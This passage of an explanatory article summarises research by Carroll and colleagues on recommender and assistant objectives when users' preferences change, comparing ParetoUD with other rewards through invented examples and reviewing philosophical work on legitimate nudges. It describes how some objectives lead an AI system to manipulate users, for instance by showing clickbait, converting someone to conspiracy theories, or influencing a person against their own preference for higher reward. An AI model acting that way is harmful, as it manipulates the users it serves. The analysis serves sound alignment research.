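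| | Bob and conspiracy theories | Derek and poetry | Clickbait | Diana and exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | Do nothing | Make him a poet | Show clickbait | Don't nudge |
| Constrained real-time | Do nothing | Do nothing | Show ordinary news | Don't nudge |
| Myopic | Do nothing | Make him a poet | Show clickbait at first | Don't nudge |
| ParetoUD | Do nothing | Do nothing | Show ordinary news | Don't nudge |

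Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid every clearly bad outcome here, but they do so by selecting inaction each time. In the clickbait example, inaction means showing the ordinary news the user would see by default. None of the four objectives would lead the system to nudge Diana to exercise, although she would approve once she had done it.

### When every state would accept a change

Carroll and colleagues use a career choice to show that ParetoUD can sometimes recommend action. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system could persuade them to do either. These invented scores fit the example:

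| | Become a cook | Become a teacher | Stay undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor while undecided | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Taylor as a cook | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Taylor as a teacher | 3 | 10 | 0 |

No choice is best when judged from all three states, but both careers are better than indecision when judged from any of them. ParetoUD therefore allows the system to encourage either career but not to leave Taylor undecided. It doesn't specify which career to encourage, so the system's choice may determine which of two people Taylor becomes. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a voting rule could divide the gains among a person's possible selves. Some voting rules would require comparing scores between states, which ParetoUD avoids.

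If a person would object to a change in even one state, that is enough to rule the change out, even if the person never enters that state. Suppose that Taylor, as a teacher, would rate becoming a cook at −1. The system could then no longer encourage Taylor to become a cook, even though Taylor would be delighted as a cook and would never have been a teacher. Objections that Taylor would have only after being manipulated also count, because the condition covers every state the system could bring about.

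The result depends heavily on what would happen without the system. If Alice would otherwise go without dinner, which is worth 0 in both states, all four of her plans for Sunday and Friday satisfy ParetoUD. If she would otherwise have stew on Sunday and a burger on Friday, those dinners total 3 by her rested scores and 2 by her tired ones. Two stews or two burgers would lower one of these totals, so ParetoUD forbids both plans. It allows a burger on Sunday and stew on Friday because the totals are the same, even though she would get each dish on the evening she didn't want it.

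ParetoUD does preserve agreement between a person's states, while maximizing real-time reward can go against it. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a person rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Influence moves them into a state where they rate being left alone at 25 and being influenced at 20. They prefer to be left alone in both states, but leaving them alone for ten steps gives a total real-time reward of 50, while influencing them until the last step gives 185.

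If no action satisfies every state, Carroll and colleagues think developers should perhaps ask whether to build the system. If they do build it, they have to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about this, because people often manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count.

### Choosing for a changing self

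Philosophers have also asked how people should plan when their values may change. Carroll and colleagues review this work and relate it to their objectives. Derek Parfit, whose example of the poet they borrowed, discussed two theories in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). On the present aim theory, people should act on their present aims and give no special weight to future ones. On the self-interest theory, they should do what will be best for them in the long run, even if it conflicts with what they want now.

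The present aim theory resembles initial reward, especially if the system replans at every step from the person's current aims. Under this theory, Alice should plan on Sunday to have stew on Friday, but on Friday she should order the burger. The self-interest theory is harder to turn into a formula, because "best in the long run" doesn't specify which of her states to judge from. Parfit also doubted that anyone could evaluate a whole life from no particular moment, since every evaluation takes place at some time.

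Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued in 2006 that people can't make some decisions rationally, because those decisions change them so deeply that their standards for judging the choice change too. L. A. Paul later made a related argument. Taylor's choice of career could be a decision of this kind.

Richard Pettigrew disagrees. In 2019, he proposed that people should choose by a weighted average of the utilities of their different selves. If Alice's rested self has weight w and her tired self has weight 1 − w, two stews are worth 6w, two burgers 4 − 4w, and one of each 2 + w. Two stews are best if w is above 0.4, and two burgers if it is below. Unlike the mixture weights in a reward model, these weights are a deliberate judgement about how much each self should count.

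Carroll and colleagues consider this a significant step forward but doubt there is a clear way to choose the weights. If people choose them again at each decision, their plans may be inconsistent. Alice might give her rested self a weight of 0.6 on Sunday and plan two stews, then lower it to 0.3 on Friday and order the burger. They also question whether people can separate the weights from their current preferences. Bob's dislike of conspiracy theories may already reflect how little he cares about being a happy believer.

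### Which changes are legitimate

L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if the people it affects are better off by their own judgement afterwards. Diana's nudge passes this test, since she is glad to have exercised, but so does Bob's conversion. Pettigrew objected in 2022 that the test fails when a nudge manipulates people into having the preferences by which they judge it. He proposed requiring that they judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it.

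Carroll and colleagues regard unambiguous desirability as a generalisation of Pettigrew's condition to long sequences of actions. Pettigrew's condition is less restrictive in one respect, because it requires only a person's overall judgement to favour the nudge. That judgement takes into account what the person values at the moment but also gives weight to their other selves. Diana may not feel like exercising but still favour the nudge overall because she gives weight to her later self. Pettigrew's condition would then allow the nudge, although ParetoUD forbids it.

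Keswani and colleagues instead distinguish reflection from fatigue by what caused the change, so their distinction doesn't rely entirely on whether the person approves of the change afterward. But even a full record of the causes might not be enough. Bob may have read the conspiracy theories carefully and found them convincing, so an observer would also have to judge whether his reasons were good.

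People can also have preferences about their own preferences. Alice expressed one when she asked her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food. A DR-MDP can represent this only indirectly, through the scores she gives later dinners, and Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions score changes of state as well. The economist David George has argued that such second-order preferences can be a basis for judging someone's welfare, as long as they don't change along with the first-order ones. This would help with Alice if she still wished, when tired, that she wanted the stew, but not with Bob if becoming a conspiracy theorist also made him glad to be one.
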